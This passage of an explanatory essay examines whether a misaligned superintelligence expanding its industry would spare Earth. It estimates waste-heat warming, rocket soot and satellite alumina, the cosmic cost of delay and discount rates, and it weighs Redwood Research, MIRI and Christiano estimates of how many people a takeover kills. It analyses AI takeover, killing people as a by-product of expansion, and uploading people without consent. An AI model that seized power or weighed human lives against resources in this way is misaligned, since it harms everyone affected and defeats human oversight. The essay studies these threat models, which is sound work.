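The other delay is the ocean, which takes years to warm. If heat release doubled every year, the top 70 metres of the sea would absorb most of the additional heat, and Earth would reach 10 °C of warming after ten or eleven years instead of eight. The delay is dangerous because machines would by then be giving off about 1,450 times today's heat, enough for more than 40 °C of warming once the sea finished warming. If the builders only stopped adding machines at that point, Earth would keep heating up, so they would have to switch most of their machines off.

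*The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) puts the thermodynamic limit to growth less than 400 years away, or about 26 years after a superintelligence is invented. To multiply energy use by 1,000 in 26 years, an economy has to grow by 30 percent a year, which is much slower than doubling every year.

Waste heat might also limit the economic growth that produces it. *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (Curtis and Lugauer, 2025) models an economy in which warming reduces output and slows technical progress. Unless heat-saving technology improves enough, the economy eventually stagnates, though it does not collapse. The paper projects 1 to 2 °C of warming from waste heat by 2100, which looks too early. Even if today's waste heat is 0.1 watts per square metre, as the paper states, growth of 1.5 percent a year would raise it to only about 0.3 by then, enough for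 a few tenths of a degree of warming at most. The mechanism is plausible for an economy of human workers. Heat would slow an automated economy later, because machines can keep working at temperatures that would kill people, though AIs need cooling too.

### The boiling point

The most dramatic date comes from *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), by Robert Nachtrieb of MIT's business school and Steven Smith of the rocket company Blue Origin. They asked when waste heat would bring Earth's surface to 373 K, the boiling point of water, and called this the Kelvin limit.

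This estimate uses a simple radiation balance. A planet at 373 K, the boiling point of water, radiates about 4.6 times as much heat as one at 255 K, so machines would have to supply 3.6 times the heat that Earth absorbs from the Sun. That is about 22,000 times today's energy use. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is 10, so the time to boiling is 10 divided by the growth rate: 1,000 years at 1 percent, 333 at 3 percent and 67 at 15 percent. Fuel would not run out first, because the oceans hold enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that could power fusion, to last more than a million years at that rate of use.

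The 67-year estimate is doubtful because it assumes that all human energy use grows by 15 percent a year from the start. That is the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, which Nachtrieb and Smith put at only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. If only AI's electricity use grew at that rate, it would take a little over a century to reach the boiling point.

Accounting for the greenhouse effect, by starting from the real surface temperature of 288 K, halves the required heat but brings the date forward by only about five years at 15 percent growth. Water vapour could matter more. In standard calculations, an atmosphere saturated with it can radiate only about 280 watts per square metre to space, however hot the surface becomes, and Earth already radiates 240. The real planet can radiate more than this limit because it has dry regions such as the subtropics, so the exact limit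 is uncertain. Even so, the surface might keep heating towards boiling at a small fraction of 22,000 times today's energy use.

The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) calls the 67 years an upper bound because Earth becomes uninhabitable well below 373 K. With the same 15 percent growth, energy use would reach the level that would cause 10 °C of warming in about 39 years.

The oceans would take much longer to boil away. Turning them all to steam takes roughly 4 × 10²⁷ joules. Machines running at Nachtrieb and Smith's limit would need more than 250 years to supply that much heat, even if none escaped.

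### Is heat likelier to kill people than darkness?

Christiano thought so. In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, he added that developing as fast as possible would kill a lot of people as a side effect.

The timing mostly supports him. If automated industry doubled its energy use every year, Earth could be 10 °C warmer about a decade after that industry matched today's energy use. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would take more than three decades to dim the Sun by 1 percent.

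But the Mercury plan starts from a single square kilometre of panels. An AI that wanted mainly the Sun's energy could launch that equipment early and keep Earth's industry modest, and Earth would then go dark before it overheated. Waste heat is the greater danger only if industry on Earth grows hundreds of times larger than the launch requires.

The amount of waste heat also depends on the source of power. *The AI Industrial Explosion* favours solar for rapid growth, because fossil fuels are finite and nuclear plants are large and slow to build. An economy run on solar would add much less heat than the table assumes. Heat alone would make most of Earth unlivable only if the economy later moved to fusion, fission or beamed power. However, Christiano's ranking covers all the by-products of industry, including greenhouse gases, which already trap far more heat than energy use releases. It therefore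 seems right for climate damage as a whole, but weaker for waste heat alone.

Waste heat is also less likely than darkness to kill everyone. It would leave cooler refuges, and most of the excess would radiate away within years or decades if the machines stopped. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, industrial expansion has about a 25 percent chance of killing a large fraction of people and a 15 percent chance of killing everyone. These are one researcher's guesses, and they cover every kind of damage from expansion, not just heat.

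*John Clark Levin's Shortform* objects that explosive industrialisation is unlikely to kill people while they passively let it happen, because they would fight back. Heat gives more warning than a swarm, and everyone would feel it. But if energy use doubled every year, it would rise from a level that eventually causes 1 °C of warming to one that eventually causes 10 °C in little more than three years. In that time, people would have to recognise the danger, agree on a response and still have the power to enforce it.

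### Would heavy industry move to space first?

An AI planning ahead would have good reasons to leave Earth, because space has far more sunlight and waste heat released there mostly misses the planet. Balbi and Lingam list expansion into space as one way a civilisation could keep growing without overheating its planet, and Zhu and Zhu describe off-world computing as a thermal quarantine.

Cooling in a vacuum is possible but requires large radiators. At 60 °C, a flat radiator gives off about 1,400 watts per square metre of panel, counting both sides, so a gigawatt of computing needs about 0.7 square kilometres. Zhu and Zhu also point out that rockets release heat on Earth, so an orbiting data centre has to run long enough to make up for its launch. A very large rocket might burn 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes, which releases about 500 megajoules per kilogram lifted. If each kilogram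 in orbit supplies 100 watts, it makes up for that heat in about two months.

Rockets would have to lift 66 billion tonnes to put 325 times today's energy use into orbit, at 100 watts per kilogram of equipment. If they did it in one year, the launches alone would release about 50 times as much heat as people's energy use does now. A sensible builder would therefore send a small amount of equipment and make the rest from material on the Moon, asteroids or Mercury. How much Earth heats up would then depend on how large industry on Earth grows before the factories in space can supply themselves. Nobody knows how long that would take, and an AI trying to expand quickly might keep building on Earth at the same time.

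Industry in space could also heat Earth if it beamed power down to factories here, because the planet would have to shed nearly all of that energy as heat. Balbi and Lingam mention sunshades as another option. To offset enough heat to eventually warm Earth by 10 °C, a shade would have to block about 5 percent of the planet's sunlight. That would take some 7 million square kilometres of material kept permanently between Earth and the Sun, and it would leave less light for crops.

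## How could industry change the air, and has this begun?

Industry began changing the air more than a century ago, when people started burning coal and oil on a large scale. Carbon dioxide still changes the climate more than anything else industry puts into the air. Rockets and satellites now also put soot and metal into the upper atmosphere, where both last much longer than they would near the ground. The amounts are small so far, but on 25 November 2026 American regulators approved a fleet of a million satellites that could multiply them many times over. Scientists still don't know whether the metal would seriously damage the ozone layer.

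### Carbon dioxide from power stations

Data centres affect the air mainly through the power stations that supply them. Impakter's *Data Centres in Space* cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres will need more than 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2026, about as much electricity as Japan uses. At the world average of a little under half a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, generating that electricity would emit roughly 450 million tonnes, or just over 1 percent of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels.

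Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere within a year or two and harms people by trapping heat. Plants and the sea soon take up about half of what people emit, but some of the rest stays in the air for thousands of years.

If an automated economy doubled the world's fossil fuel emissions every year, the carbon dioxide in the air would double in six or seven years, even if plants and the sea kept absorbing half of the emissions. That would eventually warm Earth by about another 3 °C. By then, the economy would have burned more coal, oil and gas than the world's known reserves contain, so a shortage of fuel would probably slow it down first. Burning that much would use up only about half a percent of the oxygen in the air, so heat would become a problem for people long before a lack of oxygen did.

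### Soot from rockets

Most rockets burn carbon-based fuels and emit soot. Rain and wind clear soot near the ground within weeks, but in the upper atmosphere it can last about three years, according to *SpaceX wants to put 1 million AI satellites in orbit* (Pultarova, 2026). Soot at that height absorbs sunlight, which warms the surrounding air and slightly reduces the light that reaches the surface. The warmer air can shift winds and speed up some of the reactions that destroy ozone.

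*Radiative Forcing and Ozone Depletion of a Decade of Satellite Megaconstellation Missions* (Barker, Marais and colleagues, 2026) projects a decade of emissions from an inventory of launches and re-entries in 2020–2022. It found that soot in the upper atmosphere is 540 times as effective at altering the climate as soot from cars and power plants, according to Physics World's *Soot from rocket launches is polluting Earth's upper atmosphere*. Part of the difference is that soot lasts three years in the upper atmosphere, about 50 times as long as the three weeks that soot from cars and power plants lasts. It also floats above the clouds, in full sunlight.

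The Space Review, an online magazine, objects that the launch industry is already eliminating many of these sources of pollution by changing its rockets. SpaceX's Starship burns methane, which is cleaner than the kerosene in the company's Falcon 9. But Eloise Marais, an atmospheric chemist at University College London, told Pultarova that Starship burns so much more fuel that each launch could release about as much soot. Total soot would then still grow with the number of launches. Soot is the easiest of these pollutants to undo, because most of it would be gone a few years after the launches stopped.

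### Metal from satellites

Operators usually get rid of old satellites in low orbits by letting them fall and burn up. Satellite bodies are mostly aluminium, which burns into a fine dust of aluminium oxide, or alumina.

*Potential ozone depletion from satellite demise during atmospheric reentry* (Ferreira, Huang and colleagues, 2024) simulated this process atom by atom. It estimated that a 250-kilogram satellite leaves about 30 kilograms of alumina dust, and that the satellites that re-entered in 2022 together left about 17 tonnes. The dust forms far above the ozone layer and may take up to 30 years to sink into it.

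Alumina damages ozone indirectly, by providing surfaces on which chlorine, mostly left over from old refrigerants and spray cans, changes into forms that destroy it. The reactions don't use up the alumina, so the same dust can go on causing damage for decades. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and harms crops. Sunlight constantly makes new ozone, so the layer would recover, but only after the dust or the chlorine had gone.

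A second group, led by Christopher Maloney of the University of Colorado, modelled how the dust would affect temperatures and winds. The group simulated the release of 10,000 tonnes of alumina a year at heights of 60 to 70 kilometres, varying the particle size and latitude (Rosenlof and Maloney, 2024, *Potential impacts of launch and orbital debris re-entry emissions*). The tonnage was a projection for future fleets. The composition was also an assumption, because scientists know little about what a burning satellite turns into.

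In *Modeling the atmospheric transport and possible radiative impact of alumina aerosols* (Maloney, Portmann and colleagues, 2025), simulated temperatures in the stratosphere near the poles changed by up to 1.5 °C. The strength of the polar vortex, a ring of winter winds that traps cold air over the pole, changed by up to 10 percent. The model did not include ozone chemistry.

Ferreira and colleagues expect significant ozone losses, but NOAA, the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, reports that Maloney's team suspects the changes in its model would help shrink the ozone hole over the South Pole. Both could be right. The hole forms in very cold air inside the vortex, so a warmer, weaker vortex would mean less loss there, while the dust could cause new losses elsewhere. To find out which effect is larger, researchers will need a model that includes both winds and chemistry, as well as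 measurements of real alumina in the air.

### A million data centres in orbit

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million satellites, a fleet it now calls Starmind. The FCC is the US agency that licenses satellites' use of radio frequencies. SpaceX's application refers to the Kardashev scale. The FCC explained in a footnote to its public notice that a Type II civilisation on this scale can use all the energy of its star.

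Each satellite might weigh up to 7.5 tonnes. Pultarova cites an estimate that putting them all in orbit could take 77,000 Starship launches, or about 15,300 a year. That is one every 34 minutes, compared with 324 orbital launches by the whole world in 2025. The pace would not ease once the fleet was complete, because SpaceX would probably replace each satellite after about five years. Researchers at University College London estimate that a million satellites would raise emissions from launches and re-entries to roughly 70 to 150 times current levels, according to a Reuters explainer in The Jerusalem Post, *What environmental impacts would a million SpaceX Starmind satellites have?*

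About 200,000 satellites would retire every year. SpaceX plans to steer them down over the oceans and to design them to burn up completely, which protects people from falling debris but leaves more of the metal in the air. *SpaceX's orbital data centers would create a new category of e-waste* reports that the company would instead push at least some of them away from Earth, which would keep their metal out of the air. However, with the kind of electric thrusters SpaceX uses now, propellant for the trip might make up a quarter of a satellite's mass, so the same fleet would need about a third more launches.

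If all 200,000 burned up, 1.5 million tonnes of hardware would enter the atmosphere every year. Pultarova's article mentions "tens or even hundreds of tons" of metal, which is thousands of times too low for satellites of this size. The table gives two estimates of the alumina this would produce. The lower estimate uses Ferreira and colleagues' yield of 30 kilograms from a 250-kilogram satellite. The upper estimate keeps their assumption that 30 percent of a satellite is aluminium, but assumes all of it becomes dust.

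| Source of the alumina | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Satellites that re-entered in 2022 | 17 |
| Maloney and colleagues' model | 10,000 |
| A million satellites, at Ferreira and colleagues' yield | 180,000 |
| A million satellites, if all their aluminium becomes dust | 850,000 |

The fleet would therefore release between 18 and 85 times as much alumina as the model assumed. The damage is harder to scale up than the tonnage. Multiplying the model's 1.5 °C by 18 gives 27 °C, which isn't a believable forecast. Each additional tonne should do less than the one before, because thicker dust clumps together more, and large grains fall faster and have less surface per tonne. But large temperature changes would alter the winds that carry the dust, which might keep it up for longer or concentrate it in one region. Heavy satellites full of electronics would also release copper and other metals that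 the model didn't include.

### Would it take pressure off the ground?

SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) presents orbit as the most sustainable way to meet the demand for AI. Its satellites would need no cooling water, no grid power and hardly any land. These are real advantages, because utilities are building new fossil fuel plants and keeping old ones open to supply AI data centres on the ground. Pultarova cites a forecast that AI data centres will use up to 17 percent of US electricity by 2030.

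The effect on carbon emissions is much less clear. At 150 kilowatts each, a million satellites would generate about 1,300 terawatt-hours a year, more than the projection for all the world's data centres in 2026. Generating that much electricity from gas would emit around 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If each Starship burns 1,000 tonnes of methane, 15,300 launches would emit 42 million tonnes, so orbit looks far better on this comparison.

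But Andrew Wilson, who studies space sustainability at Glasgow Caledonian University, estimates that each launch emits the equivalent of 76,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. That comes to nearly 1.2 billion tonnes a year, more than twice the emissions of the gas plants. Burning the fuel accounts for less than 4 percent of Wilson's figure, so the comparison with gas depends mostly on other sources of emissions, such as making the fuel and the rocket. *Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit* (2025) also found that computing causes more carbon emissions in orbit than on the ground. A data centre on the ground could instead run on solar panels and batteries, which would avoid most of the emissions from both gas and rockets.

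### Who checked the effect on the air?

No agency has reviewed the combined effect of all the planned launches and re-entries. In July, DarkSky International, Environment America and PEER asked for such a review, a single one covering all the orbital data centre proposals (*Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement on Orbital Data Center Applications*, 2026). They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions.

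SpaceX responded to earlier requests of this kind by arguing that the act doesn't cover activities whose effects are entirely outside the United States, and that other agencies already review launches. The first argument is doubtful, because dust from a satellite that burns up over the Pacific can spread around the world, including over the United States. The second has some merit, but launch reviews don't cover what happens when the satellites come down.

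The FCC sided with SpaceX and voted on 1 October to exempt satellite licensing from these environmental reviews (SatNews, *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews*, 2026). A senior official told Pirate Wires that opponents wanted to "trap that entire economy under multi-year environmental review." When the FCC approved Starmind eight weeks later, it held that launch emissions were outside its remit and that concerns about re-entry "remain speculative and not supported in the record."

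That is partly true, because the science is thin, and SpaceX itself acknowledges gaps in what scientists know about how satellites burn up. But a review is one way to fill those gaps. If regulators require proof of harm before they investigate, the least studied pollution will be the easiest to approve.

The FCC was much stricter about radio. SpaceX must coordinate with other satellite operators and immediately stop any transmission that causes documented harmful interference, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. Licensed users of radio frequencies can complain to a regulator whose job is to protect them, but nobody owns or holds a licence to use the air 60 kilometres up, so SpaceX can leave its dust there without paying for any harm it causes.

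The case is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. The people involved don't know what the dust will do, but a superintelligence could probably work it out, so if it kept polluting, ignorance wouldn't be the reason. The case also doesn't show that people can't control this kind of pollution. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer after scientists showed the damage, and SpaceX still needs licences that a government could tighten.

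SpaceX says it will respond to the uncertainty by starting with far fewer satellites than the maximum, monitoring their effects and making any necessary adjustments before it expands. This is a sensible way to deal with soot, whose effects would show up within a few years, but it may not work for alumina. Under the licence, SpaceX has until November 2035 to deploy the first tenth of the fleet and until November 2040 to deploy the rest, as Marcia Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*. If alumina dust takes up to 30 years to sink into the ozone layer, the fleet could be complete before the early satellites had done most of their damage. The FCC also requires a report every six months, but the contents Newsweek lists in *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* are counts of satellites, not measurements of the air.

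SpaceX aims to launch the first satellites in the third quarter of 2027 (Greenwood, *SpaceX's million-satellite plan sparks fears of collisions in space*, 2026). As of 7 December 2026, opponents in the United States and abroad were looking for ways to overturn the approval (Pultarova, *Pollution and collision risks*, 2026). Aaron Boley, who co-wrote the study of how such fleets would change the night sky, wants scientists to understand the effects on the atmosphere before anyone launches a million satellites.

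## How much would an AI give up by sparing Earth?

A patient AI that meant to settle other galaxies would probably give up less than a billionth of the resources it could ever reach. Nearly all of that loss would come from starting later rather than from leaving sunlight for Earth. But an impatient AI that cared mainly about the next few years might count a one-year delay as losing more than a third of everything it wanted.

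### Sunlight and delay

MIRI's figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is the share of the Sun's light that an AI would give up each year by leaving Earth in daylight. It does not include *delay cost*, which is the resources an AI loses for good by expanding later or more slowly than it could. An AI might incur a delay cost by keeping its factories on Earth small enough not to ruin the climate, or by stopping to move people out of the way.

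An AI that planned to expand to other galaxies would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth its sunlight. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Ord (2021) estimates that all the stars a civilisation from Earth could ever reach give off about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. Earth's sunlight is 4 × 10⁻³⁰ of that. Even if the AI left people the entire Sun, it would give up only 10⁻²⁰ of the total.

In the launch that Armstrong and Sandberg describe, the starting date matters much more than whether Earth keeps its sunlight. Depending on the type of rocket, between 24 minutes and six hours of the Sun's output would send self-copying probes to every galaxy they could reach. On arrival, each probe would build a new swarm out of local planets and launch more probes to nearby stars. Leaving Earth its light would lengthen a six-hour launch by about ten microseconds, while starting a year later would delay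 every probe by a year.

The sunlight that falls on Earth would take between 100,000 and 1.5 million years to supply the energy for such a launch. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that aiming at clusters of galaxies, and spreading out from there, might cut the energy needed by a factor of up to a thousand, but collecting that much would still take at least a century. An AI with this aim therefore has to build in space whether or not it spares Earth, and Earth is useful to it mainly as a place to start.

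### How delay puts galaxies out of reach

The expansion of the universe is speeding up. Under the standard model of cosmology, distances between galaxies that gravity doesn't hold together will eventually double about every 12 billion years. The distance to a remote galaxy grows even as a probe travels towards it, and if the galaxy is far enough away, even light will never reach it. Cosmologists call this limit the event horizon. *The Expanding Universe* (2025), an encyclopedia article, explains that the horizon exists only if the expansion keeps accelerating. Most of the galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it.

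Ord puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years, a sphere that holds about 20 billion galaxies. Each year of waiting shrinks the sphere's radius by about one light year. Because volume goes with the cube of the radius, the share of galaxies lost is three times the share of the radius lost:

3 × 1 ÷ 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year,

or roughly one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. Slower probes reach a smaller sphere, but it shrinks in proportion, so the share hardly changes for any speed above 2 percent of the speed of light.

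| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0003 |
| 1 day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.01 |
| 1 month | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.25 |
| 1 year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 |
| 3 years | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10 |
| 100 years | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 300 |

At this rate, an AI that gave people the whole Sun forever would lose as much as it would from a delay of two thousandths of a second. Leaving Earth its daylight would be equivalent to a delay of less than a trillionth of a second. Keeping the swarm's own heat off Earth is a harder engineering problem, but even if the solution wasted a tenth of the Sun's output, the loss would match a delay of less than a thousandth of a second. The solution would matter to the AI only if it held up construction.

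Besides the resources lost to the universe's expansion, an AI that waits loses starlight, because stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone collects the light. The Sun has about 5 billion years left, so each year of delay wastes about one part in 5 billion of its remaining sunlight. Small stars last far longer and large ones burn out sooner, but the average over a galaxy is probably of the same order. This could roughly double the total loss from waiting. An AI that could turn matter into energy more completely than stars do would lose much less, since the Sun radiates away only about one part in 15 trillion of its mass each year.

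Ord asks whether humanity needs to hurry and answers "Not really." Waiting a million years would lose only about 0.02 percent of the galaxies humanity could reach, and a year's wait would be worthwhile if it made the probes faster by one part in 5 billion. Speed makes a large difference. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes could reach 116 million galaxies if launched at half the speed of light and 762 million at 80 percent. An AI might therefore choose to spend years on better engines before launching, and if it could do that research without a huge industry, it might lose nothing by sparing Earth in the meantime. If the research did need a huge industry, a slow start would delay the engines too.

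The calculation also depends on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on the standard cosmological model. If the acceleration faded away, there might be no event horizon, and an AI would lose even less by delaying.

### How long would the delay be?

In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing people. He thought that keeping Earth livable for people would slow the AI by "more like a month than a year." He expected a delay of hours or days on views like MIRI's, which he finds implausible. At Ord's rate, a month's delay would lose the AI one part in 65 billion of the resources. That is within Christiano's range, which corresponds to delays of two days to five and a half years.

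Redwood Research estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. It estimates that leaving Earth undamaged and doing more of the growth in space would delay expansion by up to three years, though probably by less than one. At Ord's rate, an AI would lose about a fifth of a billionth of the resources it could reach if delayed by one year, and a little over half a billionth if delayed by three. This agrees with Redwood's conclusion that an AI would probably give up less than a billionth by sparing Earth. If wasted starlight doubles the loss, a three-year delay would lose about a billionth.

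Another guess from the same debate is a delay of about a month and a loss of one part in a trillion. These figures are inconsistent, because a month's delay would lose about 15 times that much, but both losses are so small that this makes little difference to the argument.

The weak point in all of these estimates is the delay, which is a guess in every case. A simple model shows what it depends on. Suppose an AI that ignored people would let its industry double n times more on Earth before moving into space. To spare Earth, it moves earlier, with a smaller industry, and does those n doublings in space. Then

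delay = n × (doubling time in space − doubling time on Earth).

Ten doublings multiply industry about a thousandfold. If industry doubles every 12 months on Earth and every 15 months in space, an AI that spares Earth reaches that size two and a half years later. If the doubling times are 12 days and 15 days, the delay is a month, and if they are 12 hours and 15 hours, it is a little over a day. Much of the disagreement about the delay may therefore be about how fast an automated economy would grow. Christiano said the answer depends a lot on the dynamics of the singularity, the period when AI advances extremely quickly.

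Sparing Earth might not delay an AI at all. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the total area of collectors doubles about every eight months on average, faster than an Earth economy that doubles every year. At those rates, an AI that wanted to grow quickly should leave as early as it can, which would also benefit Earth's climate. But the machines in their plan mostly make mirrors and simple engines. An industry that also had to make its own computer chips might grow much more slowly on Mercury, and it might need a large base on Earth before it could leave. One commenter on Redwood Research's notes suspected that an AI would lose a good deal of time by starting from the Moon and Mercury instead of using Earth's material.

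Even if these guesses are badly wrong, a patient AI would still give up very little by sparing Earth. If it delayed by a century, the expansion of the universe would put about one part in 55 million of the resources it could otherwise have used out of reach.

### Earth, shelters or digital copies

An AI could give up less by saving people without keeping Earth habitable. Redwood Research ranks keeping Earth habitable as the option that takes the most resources, followed by keeping people in shelters, then uploading them. Uploading means scanning a person's brain to make a digital copy of the person that runs on a computer. Redwood suggests that uploads might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, compared with less than a billionth for Earth.

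If crops grown under lamps turned 1 percent of the electricity into food, feeding eight billion people in shelters would take about 8 × 10¹³ watts. This is about four times humanity's current energy use, but only 1/2,000 of the sunlight that Earth intercepts.

For an AI that plans to settle other galaxies, though, the delay each option causes matters far more than these differences in energy. Redwood describes an AI that expands at full speed until it can build shelters, pauses as needed while it moves people into them, and then finishes its expansion. The pause accounts for most of what the AI gives up. Uploading causes a similar delay, because the AI has to find and scan people before its industry kills them. At Ord's rate, a trillionth corresponds to a delay of only two days. If the expansion had to stop for the scanning, the AI would need to scan about 46,000 people a second to finish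 in that time. It could avoid most of the delay by scanning people while its industry was still growing.

Sparing Earth might also be easier for an AI than sheltering people, contrary to the usual ranking. If industry grows as fast in space as on Earth, leaving the planet alone would barely delay the AI, and it could skip the enormous job of moving eight billion people into shelters. Moving them would save time only if wrecking Earth sped up the AI's expansion.

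The options that require the AI to give up less may not amount to sparing anyone. People in shelters would be alive, but they would have lost their homes, nearly all other living things and any means of feeding themselves without the AI. An AI that aimed only to prevent human extinction might give up even less by building room for a few thousand people and letting everyone else die.

With copies, it isn't clear that the original person survives. Someone who thinks a person is a pattern of memories and character may see uploading as a change of body, while someone who thinks a person is a living animal will see a death followed by a good imitation. Redwood Research counts an upload as death if the person didn't agree to it and would still object after reflection. This leaves the AI to judge what people would think after reflection, and it might decide that it knows better than they do. One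 commenter replied that many people, including religious people who expect their souls to live on, would find uploading more frightening than death.

The AI could also make the copies and never run them. Redwood agrees that this would be death, but expects that an AI with any motive to run the copies would do so, because running some of them would take so few resources. That seems right if the AI cares about the people. If it keeps the copies only as a record or to trade later, it may have no reason to run them.

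### What if the AI is impatient?

A *discount rate* measures how much less an agent values a benefit for each year it must wait. If an AI has a constant rate r, and sparing Earth pushes all its future benefits back by T years, it loses the fraction

1 − e^(−rT)

of their value, where e is about 2.718. For small values this is close to r × T, so a rate of 0.02 and a delay of one year give a loss of about 2 percent.

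| Discount rate per year | One-month delay | One-year delay | Three-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.02 | 0.2% | 2% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 39% | 78% |

The discount rate in the first row is close to the rate at which the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach, so it describes an AI with practically no impatience of its own. The rate in the second row is within the range economists commonly use for long-term public projects. Moving from the first rate to the second multiplies the loss from a year's delay by about 200 million. No plausible correction to the astronomy would change the loss nearly as much.

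Redwood Research recognises this exception, saying that a very small motive to keep people alive might not be enough if a month's delay made the AI lose much more than one part in a million. A discount rate of only 0.0012 percent a year reaches that threshold. Redwood also notes that an AI needn't be impatient in the ordinary sense to behave this way. An AI with a deadline, for example, might care a great deal about the next month and not at all about the next century.

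Danger has the same effect as impatience. Suppose an AI is perfectly patient, but each year until it launches its probes, there is a one in a thousand chance that someone destroys it. Waiting a year then reduces its expected gain by about a thousandth, more than five million times the loss from cosmic expansion. The danger could come from people or, more seriously, from a rival AI. But haste is dangerous too, and Ord points out that going slowly would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. An AI that feared accidents more than enemies might prefer to wait the extra year.

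A very impatient AI would have less use for the rest of the universe. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away, and if an AI discounted the future by 2 percent a year, nothing it did there would be worth anything to it now. Redwood adds that impatient AIs would have less reason to seize power, particularly if taking over took a long time, and more reason to accept deals from people. Those points make a takeover less likely. But if one happened anyway, an impatient AI would give up an unusual amount by sparing Earth, because Earth's factories and materials are close at hand.

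### Which AIs would find the cost tiny?

The claim that sparing Earth would take a tiny fraction of an AI's resources holds up well only for an AI that is patient, secure and headed for other galaxies. Such an AI could be delayed by decades and still reach more than 99.999999 percent of what it could have reached otherwise.

An AI that meant to stay in the solar system would lose nothing to cosmic expansion and would get all its energy from the Sun. Over the Sun's remaining 5 billion years, giving up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the light would be equivalent to starting a little over two years late, so the sunlight and the delay would matter about equally. If the AI left the full-sized gap and didn't catch the light that missed Earth, it would lose one part in 73,000, equivalent to starting nearly 70,000 years late. That fraction is still small, but this AI would lose more sunlight through the gap than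 through the delay.

Sparing Earth would be a significant sacrifice for an AI that is impatient or in danger. Depending on how long it had to wait, it could lose anywhere from a few percent to most of what it values. A faint wish to keep people alive would be far too weak to make the AI accept that loss.

Even a tiny fraction of the reachable universe is a large amount. A billionth of it is about 20 galaxies by Ord's count. Delaying by a single year would lose an AI three galaxies, and on his estimate of the number of stars, they contain between 20 and 2,000 stars for every person now alive. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes similarly objected that one galaxy is extremely useful however many others there are. Redwood replied that it had in mind an AI willing to devote a fixed small share of its resources to people, however much it had. An AI that instead considered what else it could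 do with three galaxies would see the delay as a very large loss.

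## Why might even a negligible cost go unpaid?

An AI that could spare Earth by giving up a billionth of its resources would still need a reason to do it. If it is wholly indifferent to people, it has no reason, however many resources it has. If it cares about them slightly, a lot depends on how it acts on that concern. An AI that sets aside a fixed share of its resources for people would probably spare Earth, but one that puts every resource to the use it values most could let people die even if it valued them quite highly.

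### The man with $170 billion

In a 2024 essay published by MIRI, Yudkowsky disputes the claim, popular among people who want faster AI development, that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He multiplies Earth's share of the Sun's light by the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, then about $170 billion, and gets $77.18. Arnault would never notice losing that sum, but he doesn't give it to every stranger who wants it.

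Leaving a hole means losing a little energy, and an agent accepts a loss only for the sake of something it values. It therefore has a reason to leave a hole facing Earth only if it values something on Earth. Arnault could easily spend $77 of his $170 billion on a cookie, but Yudkowsky argues that whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

Yudkowsky uses the Arnault example only to show that AIs won't necessarily leave us alone just because they are rich. He isn't claiming that Arnault is mean. (After the Notre-Dame fire in 2019, Arnault's family and company pledged €200 million for the rebuilding, but the cathedral was a cause they had chosen.) Yudkowsky argues separately that an AI won't care about people. He adds that if developers could make one care, the solar system wouldn't need to be large, because human bodies run on so little energy.

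Spending at random wouldn't help either. If Arnault spent $77 on one random thing after another, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more things he could spend it on than that.

A wholly indifferent AI, by definition, does not care who had the sunlight first, so the fact that people already have it gives the AI no reason to leave it to them. Humans mostly do care about that sort of thing. If Arnault took over a small firm and had to decide whether to keep paying its founder a pension of $77 a year, most people in his place would pay. The pension is a fairer comparison for the people on Earth than a gift, because they are asking to keep something they already have.

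Soares makes the same point about greed for small things in *But why would the AI kill us?*, arguing that an indifferent AI need not choose between the Sun and the living world because it can take both. All that matters is whether burning the biosphere yields more energy than gathering it uses. He recalled, without rechecking the calculation, that the living matter on a square metre holds about ten times the energy of the sunlight that falls there in a day. This seems about right for land. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon and would release some 2 × 10²² joules if burned.

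The biosphere stores about as much energy as humans use in 35 years, but the Sun puts out that much in 55 millionths of a second. The biosphere would be most useful to an AI at the start, before it had many solar collectors. Later its energy would be negligible, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to leave it alone unless taking it was more trouble than it was worth.

### Would an AI want all the sunlight?

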